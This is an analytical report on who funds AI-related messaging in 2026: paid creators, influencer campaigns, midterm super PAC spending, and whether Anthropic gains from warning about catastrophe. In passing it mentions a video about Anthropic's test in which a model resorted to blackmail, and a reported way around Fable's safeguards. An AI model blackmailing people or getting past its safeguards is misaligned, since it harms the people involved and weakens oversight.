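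The same approach would work for money from the other side. TBPN's recordings are public, so researchers could measure how much time the hosts spent on OpenAI's failures, and how many guests came from OpenAI's rivals, before and after 2 April 2026. They could then compare any changes with those at similar shows that kept their owners. They could also check whether newsrooms covered AI more favourably after joining the Lenfest programme.

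## Who pays creators and advertisers to talk about AI?

Campaigners who fear an AI catastrophe and political groups backed by AI investors both pay creators with large followings and buy advertisements. Sponsoring a single video costs far less than buying a talk show or paying a reporter for a year. In 2026, two networks, one tied to Anthropic and the other to OpenAI's president, also spent more than $110 million on the American midterm elections.

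### Sponsored warnings

ControlAI, a British nonprofit that warns about the dangers of superintelligent AI, got just over 8,000 views on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026. One video it paid a creator to make got 1.6 million, and an episode of the science show SciShow that it sponsored got 1.8 million. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reports these figures, along with the explanation from ControlAI's head, Andrea Miotti, that many people now get their information from creators.

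The Future of Life Institute has paid for 30 projects since it set up a programme for digital creators in 2025, and its application form lists a budget of $100,000 a month. The Frame Fellowship in Berkeley, California, trains a dozen or so experienced creators for eight weeks, during which 60 percent of what they post must concern AI's impact on society. Like Tarbell's list of topics, this rule sets the subject but not the conclusion, so optimistic videos would also qualify. But the organisers probably did not have such videos in mind, since the fellows heard from speakers such as Jeffrey Ladish, a former Anthropic engineer who starts conversations with strangers in bars by saying that we might all die.

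Hank Green, who makes SciShow, took ControlAI's sponsorship although he leans towards thinking it "silly to think AI would kill us". He said he wanted his viewers to meet a range of views, and his personal channel has also run unsponsored interviews with critics of AI hype. His case is evidence that ControlAI pays some creators who don't agree with it, so viewers can't infer a creator's opinion from a sponsored episode.

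Creators can attract an audience with alarming content even when no campaigner pays them. Drew Spartz, whose YouTube channel Species covers AI safety, told the fellows about a video on Anthropic's blackmail test that did poorly at first. He replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", using a detail from Anthropic's paper, and the video went on to get 10 million views. This is one creator's account of one video, and YouTube might have started recommending it for other reasons. Still, a creator could easily conclude from it that more alarming titles draw more viewers.

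### Advertisements about children and work

In early 2026 the Future of Life Institute launched "Protect What's Human", an $8 million series of advertisements in the United States and its largest known campaign on AI. Combs, in *'Protect what's human'*, quotes two of the 60-second scripts. In one, a narrator wonders whether the next generation will have the friends, mentors and first dates that shaped their parents, and says that machines can't raise children. In the other, the narrator praises the hands that built America, and the advertisement ends with a written appeal to viewers to regulate AI.

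Neither quoted script mentions extinction, although the institute had organised a petition to prohibit superintelligence a few months earlier. Research by the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety, may explain why. According to the *Inquirer*, it ranked existential risk last among the public's concerns about AI, behind job losses and the effect on human relationships. The advertisements address those two concerns. If they work, they will increase support for regulation among people who already worry about their children or their jobs, without necessarily changing anyone's view of the chance of catastrophe.

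The institute calls the campaign "pro-human" and says it isn't against technology. One endorser, Megan Garcia, sued Google and the chatbot company Character.AI after her son took his own life following long conversations with a chatbot. She later settled. Her warning comes from experience, but an advertisement that features it can also build support for the institute's much broader programme.

### Build American AI

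On the other side, the best-documented funder is Build American AI, the nonprofit arm of Leading the Future, a network of super PACs that wants light regulation. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) describes the nonprofit's purpose as advertising for the industry's legislative goals, above all a single set of federal rules in place of state laws.

Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* estimates from Google and Meta data that by March 2026 Build American AI had spent between $500,000 and $600,000 on advertisements asking people to help America "beat China" and to leave their contact details. The group spent about a dollar for each of the more than 500,000 people who signed up, then described them as grassroots supporters. One advertisement called on Congress to act now, which a worried viewer could easily take as a demand for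 strict rules, but the group's template letter to legislators asks them to clear away unnecessary regulations.

Transformer is a Tarbell publication, so it has a clear interest in embarrassing the industry's campaigners, but the spending estimate doesn't depend on its opinions. Transformer also criticised Public First Action, a nonprofit that wants stricter rules, for presenting itself as an opponent of "Big Tech" when its only disclosed donor was Anthropic, then valued at $380 billion.

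Build American AI also paid influencers, as *WIRED* reported in spring 2026. IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat* describes a two-phase campaign. Lifestyle creators first praised American AI in posts about family routines and personal productivity. Agencies then asked creators to warn about China, suggesting they do it while cooking or looking after their children. Some creators refused because they disliked the focus on China or didn't want to make their lifestyle content political.

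Creators received offers of up to $5,000 for a TikTok video, according to The Insider's *Американская НКО оплатила кампанию в соцсетях в поддержку ИИ*, a Russian news site's summary of the *WIRED* report. In the sample script, the creator has just learned that China is trying hard to overtake the United States in AI, worries about their family's personal data and American jobs, and declares support for the American team. *WIRED* learned of the campaign from creators who had received offers and from an employee of SM4, one of the marketing agencies.

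OpenAI said it had no corporate ties to Leading the Future or Build American AI and had given them no money or other support. Palantir, a data company whose co-founder backs the network, also denied funding them. However, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, together gave Leading the Future $25 million of their own money, and Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) says OpenAI's global policy chief reportedly helped conceive the group.

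"Protect What's Human" is recognisably an advertising campaign, with a professional narrator and a slogan. The TikTok script, by contrast, has a creator present a talking point as a personal discovery, which is misleading even if all its claims about China are true. A ControlAI sponsorship would deserve the same criticism if it required creators to pretend to be alarmed.

### Meme accounts and tracked links

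Two investigations looked for undisclosed payments. Both involve The Midas Project, a nonprofit that campaigns for more accountability from AI companies and so opposes the people being investigated.

*A Pro-AI Super PAC’s Secret Meme Sockpuppets* links the super PAC network to several accounts on X that mocked its opponents. It is by Taylor Lorenz, who wrote the *WIRED* report, and Tyler Johnston, who founded The Midas Project. One of the accounts, "Doomers are dumb", appeared ten days after Build American AI filed its incorporation papers. It posted ordinary jokes until October 2025, when Build American AI began to campaign publicly, and then turned to AI. An account it argued with, a supposed AI sceptic called "Jonathan Doomer", began posting about AI on the same day. The shared date suggests that one person may have been running both accounts. Dates alone wouldn't establish who was paying,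 since many accounts started posting about AI that autumn.

The larger investigation appeared in November 2026 in Model Republic, The Midas Project's publication. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* concludes that more than 80 influencers on X have "likely been paid" over more than a year to share articles, most of them favourable to the AI industry. The case rests on the links in the posts:

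1. An influencer posts a shortened link to an article.
2. The link passes almost instantly through another address, mycreator.studio, which carries a code for the influencer and the campaign.
3. The reader lands on the article, and in many cases the final web address contains a tag naming "urban_legend" as the source of the visit.

The marketing company Urban Legend pays creators for each click or action, according to earlier *WIRED* reporting. Its 2023 terms promise creators fees for tracked results. One influencer who had shared over a hundred tracked links posted an invitation to become "a paid influencer", with a link to sign up. The company declined to comment.

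This is good evidence that Urban Legend organised the posts and fairly good evidence that it paid for them, but much weaker evidence of who hired the company. One post disclosed that it was an advertisement and named Build American AI. Other campaigns promoted articles by an adviser to Innovation Council Action, a nonprofit aligned with President Trump. Several served the interests of the chipmaker Nvidia, though Nvidia may not have paid for them. The posts most often argued either that Anthropic and OpenAI were too "woke" or that the administration was right about selling chips to China. Build American AI belongs to a network that OpenAI's president helps to fund, so it is unlikely to have paid for attacks on OpenAI, and Urban Legend probably had several clients with different aims.

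Model Republic identified roughly two dozen AI campaigns, only three of which promoted articles that took a cautious view of the technology. Payment per click gives influencers a reason to write whatever gets followers to click, so a sponsor that wants to reassure the public may end up paying for posts that provoke outrage instead. Some of the articles also appear to have been paid for. The website Trending Politics had filed four of its five promoted pieces as sponsored, so readers who followed those links probably went from one advertisement to another.

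### What the groups spent on the midterms

Both networks that fought over AI regulation in the 2026 elections got money from the AI industry. *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, a Bloomberg story republished by NDTV Profit, gives post-election totals. Futurism lists the plans that the groups backed by Meta and by Trump's allies announced in spring 2026, and other trackers partly record what followed.

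| Group | Funders | Aim | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and their firm; Greg and Anna Brockman | Light federal rules that override state AI laws | At least $54 million spent |
| Public First | Anthropic; its chief executive, Dario Amodei; donors it need not name | Stricter safeguards | More than $63 million spent, by its own count |
| Meta's committees | Meta | State candidates friendly to the AI industry | $65 million planned; $1.6 million recorded by 6 March 2026 |
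| Innovation Council Action | Undisclosed; endorsed by Trump's adviser David Sacks | Candidates who support Trump's AI plans | $100 million promised; no election spending found by June 2026 |

The side that wanted stricter rules therefore spent more than the side that wanted lighter ones, but the figures depend on how spending is counted. Tech Influence Watch, a tracker run by the writer Molly White, counts only money reported as spent for or against federal candidates. Its page *Leading the Future* (Citation Needed) lists $37.3 million in spending by that network across 50 races. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, quotes the tracker's total for all AI super PACs as $79 million, which leaves about $42 million for all other groups combined, including Public First. The larger Bloomberg figures probably include costs other than advertising and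 spending on state races, such as the more than $2 million that Leading the Future spent supporting Florida's new governor.

The $1.6 million figure for Meta comes from *AI PAC Independent Expenditures* (2026), whose data end before most of the campaign, so it is a poor guide to the final total. Transformer's *What’s happened to MAGA’s $100m AI push?* found no spending by Innovation Council Action in federal and state records almost three months after the group's launch. The group responded that reports of its spending and structure were accurate. The November investigation of influencers links the group to some of the promoted articles, so it may have been active in ways that election filings don't capture.

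This spending is small by the standards of American politics. The two big networks' combined $117 million or so is about 1 percent of the more than $11 billion spent on political advertising up to just before the vote. Elon Musk alone spent more than $445 million.

### Ads that leave out AI

Spending by AI super PACs also did less to shape the public's picture of AI than its size suggests. In *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, published by the investigative news organisation Bellingcat, Koltai (2026) analysed more than 300 online video ad campaigns and found that the ads often do not mention AI. Texas Tribune (2026) found that most of these groups' ads in Texas do not mention it either. A typical ad promised that a candidate would advance American innovation, support law enforcement and make life more affordable.

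The groups adjusted their message to the voters. Leading the Future paid to promote a Utah Democrat, Ben McAdams, as someone who "fought back against MAGA", and a Texas Republican, Chris Gober, as a "MAGA warrior". Public First's super PACs also paid for ads in Texas for a Republican and a Democrat, with opposite attitudes to Trump. Both networks have one arm for each party. This is a sensible way to win goodwill in Congress whichever party controls it, but viewers learn nothing new about AI from the ads.

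People who heard about AI in a political ad were more likely to hear about it from a candidate, who was probably criticising it. Tech Oversight Project's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 races for Congress or governor in which Democrats' ads criticised the technology industry, at an estimated cost of $60 million. The group had found only two ads mentioning Big Tech between 2020 and 2024. It campaigns against large technology companies and urges Democrats to keep using the message, so it has reason to count generously. One of its examples, an ad linking Nevada's governor to Musk, is more about billionaires than AI. But even if only a quarter of the $60 million paid for messages about AI, that would be nearly twice the cost of "Protect What's Human".

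Most of these ads were about the cost of living, data centres and political favours, and a few were about AI's dangers or its use in denying health care. They would give voters reasons to think AI is bad for people like them, but hardly any reason to think its effects will be as large as those of human intelligence.

### Did the spending backfire?

Before the vote, Landymore (2026), in *AI Billionaires Are Flooding Money Into Politics to Influence Elections*, argued that the industry's money was hurting its own cause. Landymore cited a survey of more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio, three quarters of whom said they would be less likely to vote for a candidate who had accepted a donation from an AI super PAC. Guardrails Action, which ran the survey, campaigns against the industry. The question as reported also describes an illegal donation, since federal law bars super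 PACs from giving to candidates and they have to spend the money themselves. Respondents knew about the AI money because the pollster had just told them, but a voter who sees an ad about drug prices from Jobs and Democracy PAC won't know about it unless somebody explains.

In some races, opponents told voters about a candidate's support from AI super PACs. Democrats in North Carolina attacked the Republican Laurie Buckhout for her AI super PAC support, and Buckhout lost. In South Carolina, Annie Andrews called the Republican senator Darline Graham "Data Center Darline" and beat her, in a state Trump won by 18 points in 2024. Committees linked to Leading the Future had spent about $5 million on Graham.

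These defeats are weaker evidence than they look. Graham's backers stepped in during the last weeks because the seat was already in danger, so the spending may have followed her weakness rather than caused it. Democrats also won across the country that night. According to Stan, *Fortune* found that in the closest races most Republicans backed by either AI network lost. If voters had been punishing opposition to regulation, the Republicans supported by Public First should have done better. Voters may have disliked AI money of any kind, but a general swing against Republicans explains the pattern just as well.

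The networks' win rates don't show whether their spending helped, either. Of Leading the Future's 48 candidates, 41 won, with two races still undecided when Bloomberg counted. Public First backed 17 candidates, and 10 won. But Leading the Future had mostly chosen safe seats, where its candidates were likely to win anyway. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), The Intercept's analysis of federal records, found in late October that only 5 percent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races.

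A Democratic primary in New York City in June did more than any other contest to build the industry's fearsome reputation. Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written New York's AI safety law, lost after Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him, even though Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result is hard to call a victory for either network. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) quotes Bores telling The Intercept that the spending had "really served to elevate the issue of AI". The money may have raised AI's salience, but a losing candidate is hardly a neutral judge of that, and nobody seems to have surveyed the district before and after.

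The best evidence that the spending backfired comes from the donors. After the Bores race, Greg Brockman dropped a planned second gift of $25 million amid protests from OpenAI's staff. Ron Conway, Leading the Future's only named Democratic donor, said through a spokesperson that he wouldn't give again. In October Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Some politicians who received help also proved unreliable allies. Byron Donalds, the Florida governor-elect, supported state AI rules that the network's funders oppose.

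Whether the industry got what it wanted from Congress is a separate question. Jesse Hunt, a spokesman for Leading the Future, pointed out that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate, so friendly legislators can be valuable even when the public is hostile. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, a summary of TechCrunch's reporting, reports that the network plans to spend again in 2028.

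The industry's campaign doesn't seem to have made Americans much more hopeful or more worried about AI. Pew's measure of concern barely changed between June 2025 and June 2026, a period that covers the influencer campaigns, "Protect What's Human" and most of the primaries. The messages could have cancelled each other out, or few people may have noticed them.

### What a viewer can find out

The US Federal Trade Commission expects people who are paid to endorse a product to say so clearly, in order to protect shoppers. Praising American innovation while making breakfast isn't obviously selling a product, so it is uncertain how far the rule applies to creators who do this. The Instagram creator Melissa Strahle, who has 1.4 million followers, labeled her April 2026 post as an advertisement, but *WIRED* found that the label didn't name the sponsor. The Insider later noticed an added line about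 a partnership with Build American AI. Until then, followers could tell that someone had paid for the post but not that the sponsor had a political aim.

Super PACs face stricter rules. They must put their names on their ads and report to the Federal Election Commission who their donors are and what they spend for or against a candidate. But viewers can't tell from a name like American Mission or Jobs and Democracy PAC that the money comes from the AI industry. The commission's rules on online ads apply to space that a group buys on a website or platform, and it is much less clear that they cover a creator who is paid to post on a personal account.

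Nonprofits such as Build American AI and Public First Action needn't name their donors, and they don't have to disclose how much they have raised and spent until their annual tax filing, as Transformer explains. They leave an earlier record only if they spend directly on elections or give to a super PAC. The super PAC can then truthfully list the nonprofit as its donor, without revealing who funded the nonprofit. Anthropic says the $40 million it has given Public First Action can't go to elections. Outsiders can't easily check what that condition achieves, because a gift that pays for other work frees other donors' money for campaigning.

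Issue advertising leaves even less of a record. In May 2026 Leading the Future endorsed 16 Republican state legislators in eight states and supported them with "awareness campaigns" run by Build American AI. According to *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, these count as issue ads, so no filing shows how much was spent.

Even when a filing exists, it may not show who got the money. Campaign Legal Center's *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* (2026) describes a complaint to the election commission alleging that American Mission and Think Big, the two partisan arms of Leading the Future, paid for goods and services through shell companies to conceal their spending. The Intercept reported that the network had passed more than $30 million through new Delaware companies. If the allegation is right, the filings don't show whether a payment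 ended up with a television station, a polling firm or an agency that hires influencers.

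## Do AI companies gain from warning about catastrophe?

Anthropic helped to pay for the 2026 campaign for stricter AI rules. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 percent. In November the company sold $81.3 billion of shares to the public. Many critics think the warnings are part of the sales pitch. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September with a warning about extinction, wrote that his was "not a marketing stunt" (Axios, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, 2026), but that is weak evidence, because someone who was marketing would also deny it. Sales figures, share prices and new laws would be better evidence of whether AI companies gain from such warnings.

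### From criti-hype to fear marketing

The suspicion that AI companies gain from warning about catastrophe is older than Anthropic's share sale. Lee Vinsel, who teaches science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, introduced the term "criti-hype" in a 2021 essay on technology and its critics, and Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All* applies it to AI. For example, if a start-up boasts that its gene editing will soon produce genius babies, a critic who warns of a world divided between geniuses and everyone else has accepted the boast without asking whether the product works.

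LeCun (2023) recommended the essay a few months after ChatGPT came out, describing criti-hype as work that magnifies a technology's imagined dangers and feeds on its advocates' hype. In that version, gullible critics believe the companies' boasts. The charge against AI companies goes further, claiming that they also supply the fear.

Warnings of catastrophe could benefit AI companies in several ways. One is by advertising their products, since a product that might end the world must be powerful. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) makes this argument about system cards, the documents in which companies describe a model's tests and failures. OpenAI's card for GPT-4 included an alarming story about the model without mentioning the prompts and human help behind it. No law required OpenAI to publish the card, and the magazine suggests that such stories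 are better than any advertising a company could buy. Ben Thompson, who writes the business newsletter Stratechery, sympathises with this view in *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*. In April 2026 Anthropic called its Mythos Preview model too dangerous to release publicly, and two months later it released Fable, a version with guardrails.

Warnings could also lead to rules that hurt smaller rivals. Suppose a safety law costs every developer $20 million a year. That would be 0.05% of revenue for a company with $40 billion in sales, but 20% for a start-up with $100 million. Economists use the term regulatory capture when an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. The Star's *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers* (2026) reports that David Sacks, formerly President Trump's chief AI adviser, accuses Anthropic of seeking this, and that LeCun has argued much the same.

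Other critics say that talk of extinction distracts people from harm AI is already doing. The linguist Emily Bender told the BBC that this harm includes environmental destruction and the exploitation of workers (Tech Policy Lab, *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says*, 2026). Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging app Signal, pointed to job losses and surveillance.

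The timing of some warnings made it look more plausible that AI companies gain from them. In June, days after filing confidentially to go public, Anthropic suggested that the world might benefit from slowing AI development, according to Bloomberg Government's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026). Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI hype, called the talk of a slowdown "pre-IPO marketing" meant to calm a hostile public. Three months later, many people saw the warnings by Anthropic's researchers as either a blunder or fear marketing before the share sale, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*.

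Some of these accusations conflict. Marcus thought the companies were trying to soothe the public, while most of the others think they were trying to frighten it. Bender doubts that the products are as powerful as their makers claim, but a law restricting rivals could help Anthropic even if the company's claims were true. More than one accusation could be right, since companies address several audiences, but evidence for one isn't necessarily evidence for the others.

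### Warnings from people outside the companies

Many people who warn about extinction have no AI product to sell. Yudkowsky has never worked for a leading AI company. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel prize for work on neural networks, left Google in 2023 and puts the chance of extinction at 10 to 20 percent. Former staff may still own shares, and campaigners need to please donors, but neither group gains much when a business buys a Claude subscription.

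The worry also predates the products. In 1965, Good wrote about machines that might not be "docile", when nobody could have sold one. Sam Altman wrote in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival, months before he helped found OpenAI and more than seven years before ChatGPT. Altman's case is less clear than Good's, because OpenAI recruited its first researchers and donors partly by promising to make AI safe, so fear can attract money before there is a product to sell.

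The companies that earn the most from AI mostly play down the risk of catastrophe, though they should be the loudest in warning of it if such warnings sold AI. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said in 2016 that fears of an AI takeover were more hysterical than valid, and Jeff Bezos of Amazon called them overhyped in 2018. Nvidia's Jensen Huang compared AI to a microwave oven in 2023. Google, OpenAI and Meta all opposed a 2024 California bill that would have imposed safety rules on the largest models, and AI investors who want light regulation fund the super PAC Leading the Future.

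This is good evidence that the industry as a whole doesn't profit from warning about catastrophe, but it doesn't rule out that Anthropic does. Nvidia sells chips to every developer and would lose orders in a slowdown. A company competing with OpenAI for cautious customers, such as banks and hospitals, might well profit from a reputation for being careful. Anthropic is also the company whose political money supports stricter rules, so this evidence doesn't refute the charge of regulatory capture against it.

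A simpler objection to the advertising theory is that a company can advertise AI's power by promising to cure cancer, as Anthropic and its competitors often do. That places AI just as high on Silver's scale as a threat of extinction does, without frightening anyone. Defenders of the theory therefore have to explain what warning of extinction adds. Perhaps people find a seller more believable when it criticises its own product.

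### Sales and the share price

Anthropic's revenue was $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, up from $2.5 billion in the same months of 2025 (Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*). Third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, 47 percent above the second quarter (The Tech Portal, 2026, *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since*). These figures imply revenue of about $4.7 billion in the first quarter and $11.5 billion in the second. Sales therefore more than doubled in the quarter when Anthropic announced a model too dangerous to release, which at first sight fits the marketing theory.

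But the models people were buying had also improved, and growth slowed in the third quarter, which ended just after the September warnings. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, on thezvi, attributes the slowdown to stronger competitors, unpopular versions of Claude and perhaps the summer season. No other company sold the same models without warning about risk, so the revenue figures can't separate the effect of the warnings from that of the products.

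The valuation is just as ambiguous. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in June. In early October, people were discussing a valuation of $2 trillion. In November it sold shares at $83 each, which made it worth $1.1 trillion, or $1.5 trillion counting options and similar claims on shares. The shares closed 17 percent above the offer price on the first day, even though US stock indexes were at seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). The warnings clearly didn't ruin the sale, but it's impossible to tell from these prices whether they helped.

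When Axios reporters asked Naveen Sarma, an analyst at the credit-rating firm S&P, whether investors cared about an AI apocalypse, he answered "No" (*AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries*, 2026). Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence thought the attention was just what a company wants before a share sale. According to the article, if AI is dangerous, governments and companies have to buy it to defend themselves. Paul Kedrosky, an investor, said some others feared that the talk would backfire by leading the White House to take a stake in the company.

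Singh's reasoning works for cyberattacks but poorly for extinction. A bank can buy software that finds security holes before criminals do, but no obvious product would protect it from extinction. The warnings most likely to raise sales are therefore about hacking, like those that came with Mythos.

Anthropic's prospectus is weaker evidence that the company uses fear as marketing than headlines about it suggested. Its risk section runs to about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*), and warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". But companies have a legal reason to list every danger, because shareholders find it harder to sue over a risk they knew about. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, says in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that sprawling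 lists are common. thezvi complains that the prospectus mentions extinction only briefly and makes Anthropic sound as normal as possible. If Anthropic thought warnings of extinction helped sell shares, it would presumably have given them more space in the prospectus.

Anthropic had no public share price until 19 November, so nobody could directly measure the market's reaction to the September warnings. Researchers can now compare how its shares and those of similar companies move in the days after each new warning, which would test the theory much better than a year's revenue does.

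### The export order of June 2026

On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the rule covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't comply without switching the models off for everybody, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company restored Fable 5 at the start of July, after the department relaxed the controls. In *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) calls the result a fragile truce.

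LeCun blamed Amodei's "fear-mongering" and wrote, "One reaps what one sows." *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban*, a *Financial Times* analysis, found that in 2026 about five in every 1,000 words from Anthropic and Amodei concerned risk, regulation or restrictions, against 0.6 for OpenAI and Altman. If the warnings did bring on the order, they were expensive. At the rate Anthropic was growing, 18 days of total sales came to very roughly $3 billion, though the loss must have been a fraction of that because its other models stayed on sale.

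But comparing two companies can't show that the words caused the order, because Anthropic, unlike OpenAI, was also in a dispute with the military. It had refused to let the military use its models for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and in February Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using them. One comment in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* attributes the June order to that dispute and expresses doubt that the model had seriously frightened anyone. A federal court ruled in August that the government had retaliated against Anthropic in the dispute, but an appeals panel upheld the Pentagon's action in September.

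The government's stated concern was a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. *Concerning macrostrategic implications of Fable 5 export*, a sympathetic post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that other leading models had the same weakness and that the government singled Anthropic out. If that is right, a feud explains the order better than alarm about the technology. The post also argues that Anthropic had invited scrutiny by publicising Mythos's hacking abilities, so the warnings may have been a pretext for officials rather than their actual reason.

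The episode is evidence against the claim that warning about catastrophe is a safe and easy way to make money. Even if the warnings caused a loss, that wouldn't prove Anthropic's motives were pure, because companies also run advertising campaigns that fail.

### Useful rules, lawsuits and data centres

If Anthropic wanted rules that would burden its rivals, it had little success in Washington. In August, the Trump administration finished a framework for testing advanced models but didn't publish it. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes the framework as voluntary only in name. Anthropic had argued that the government should be able to block unsafe models, so it got part of what it asked for, but its own models had been the first to be blocked.

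Some state rules fit the regulatory-capture theory poorly because they apply to large developers. Illinois's governor, JB Pritzker, described his state's new AI safety law as applying to large developers. Such a law exempts the start-up in the $20 million example, but it can still burden a large competitor that spends less on safety.

Anthropic's June proposal for a coordinated pause deserves more suspicion. The pause would apply only if no competitor used it to get ahead. That condition protects Anthropic's position, and few people expect the industry to meet it soon, so the company can support a pause in public without much risk of having to stop. On the day of the share sale, Amodei promised, without any such condition, that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record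 IPO*). If Anthropic ever delays a profitable model while OpenAI releases one, it will be much harder to argue that its warnings are marketing.

Warnings can also create legal trouble. Moran mentions a lawsuit in which advocacy groups allege that Anthropic and other developers knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm. A company that has spent years describing the danger will find it hard to plead ignorance, so this legal risk falls mainly on the companies that warn.

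Opposition to data centres is a larger commercial threat, but extinction warnings probably didn't start it. In August, before Coxon resigned, Gizmodo's *Anthropic Is Reportedly Being Upfront With Would-Be Investors About AI Backlash* cited a CNBC report that the company's prospectus would list public hostility to AI and data centres as a key risk. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that until September the backlash was mostly about jobs, deepfakes, power bills and data centres.

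Still, Anthropic has a great deal to lose if people frightened of AI join the neighbours already angry about data centres. It has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. A company that needs so many new buildings has a strong reason not to scare the public, and would probably do so only if it believed the danger was real or misjudged the reaction.

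### Reassurance also serves sellers

Reassuring people about AI can advertise a product, keep regulators away and draw attention from harm at least as well as frightening them can. According to Cade Metz's *Genius Makers*, Mark Zuckerberg invited Elon Musk to a meeting in 2014 to persuade him to tone down his warnings, because Zuckerberg didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would harm the world. Few warnings about AI have a commercial motive as clearly documented as this one.

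Altman's statements changed as OpenAI grew. By late 2023 he no longer thought everyone would go extinct, and his 2024 essay on the future of AI did not mention extinction. The change fits the theory that reassuring people benefits a company once it has customers and regulators to consider. Altman may also have changed his mind because the models behaved better than he had feared.

The same tests apply to reassurance. If it benefits companies, those that reassure should face lighter rules and sell more. OpenAI, with its 0.6 words per 1,000, avoided the June order and, by thezvi's account, grew faster than Anthropic in the third quarter. This is weak evidence that reassurance helps, because OpenAI had also released a strong new model. Anthropic's spring sales are similarly weak evidence that warning helps. If reassurance harms companies, they should lose trust after accidents, and most Americans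 already had little confidence in AI companies in 2024.

LeCun and Sacks have interests too, though their arguments about Anthropic may still be right. LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist when he began attacking criti-hype, and strict rules would have been a problem for Meta. Sacks endorsed a political group that backs candidates who support Trump's AI plans.

### Motive and truth

When someone has a motive to make a claim, their statement is weaker evidence for it, but the motive doesn't make the claim less likely to be true. Companies that sell smoke alarms, for example, profit from the fear of fire, but house fires are still a real danger.

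Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10 percent chance that AI poses a serious danger of catastrophe. The reader also thinks Anthropic would warn about it 90 percent of the time if the danger were real, and 60 percent of the time if it weren't, because warnings are good for business. Hearing the warning should then raise the reader's estimate to about 14 percent. If Anthropic were equally likely to warn either way, the estimate should stay at 10 percent. It should fall only if Anthropic were more likely to warn when the danger wasn't real than when it was, and a profit motive doesn't imply that. By the same reasoning, Huang's reassurance should lower the reader's estimate only a little.

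The Daily Wire, a conservative outlet, called the September warnings a deliberate operation to win regulation, but still concluded that the concerns should be taken seriously. Its evidence of coordination was that several advocacy groups with a common donor reposted Coxon's message within minutes. People with the same worry often have the same donors and follow the same accounts, so this doesn't show that Anthropic planned the resignation.

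What companies say in private would be better evidence of sincerity. If the warnings were marketing, executives should sound more frightened in public than among colleagues. Coxon reported the reverse, and Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, wrote that more senior employees tend to be more concerned. Both accounts come from the same side of the dispute, but internal messages released in a court case could test them.

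A company can gain from warnings its employees sincerely believe. Anthropic can hire researchers who fear AI, much as a foundation can fund reporters whose views it already likes, and nobody has to lie. The company's commercial interest then affects which true things it says most often. For example, it may talk more about superintelligence than about the electricity its data centres use.

This makes the distraction charge plausible, but when Allaham and colleagues counted news stories up to 2024, extinction was a minor subject. Researchers haven't yet repeated the count for 2026, when extinction became a much bigger story.

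Speakers with a stake in AI are also hard to replace as sources, because AI companies see new models weeks before the public does, and early results from future models months ahead.

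## Does coverage change what people believe and understand about AI?

Several teams published experiments in 2025 and 2026 on whether warnings and reassurances about AI change people's minds. They gave different material about AI to randomly assigned groups and compared the groups' answers. Most of the effects they found were small.

### Do extinction headlines distract people from present harms?

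In 2023 the editors of *Nature* shared Emily Bender's complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. *Big bang, low bar*, an article on how the public debates risk, quotes them. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*.

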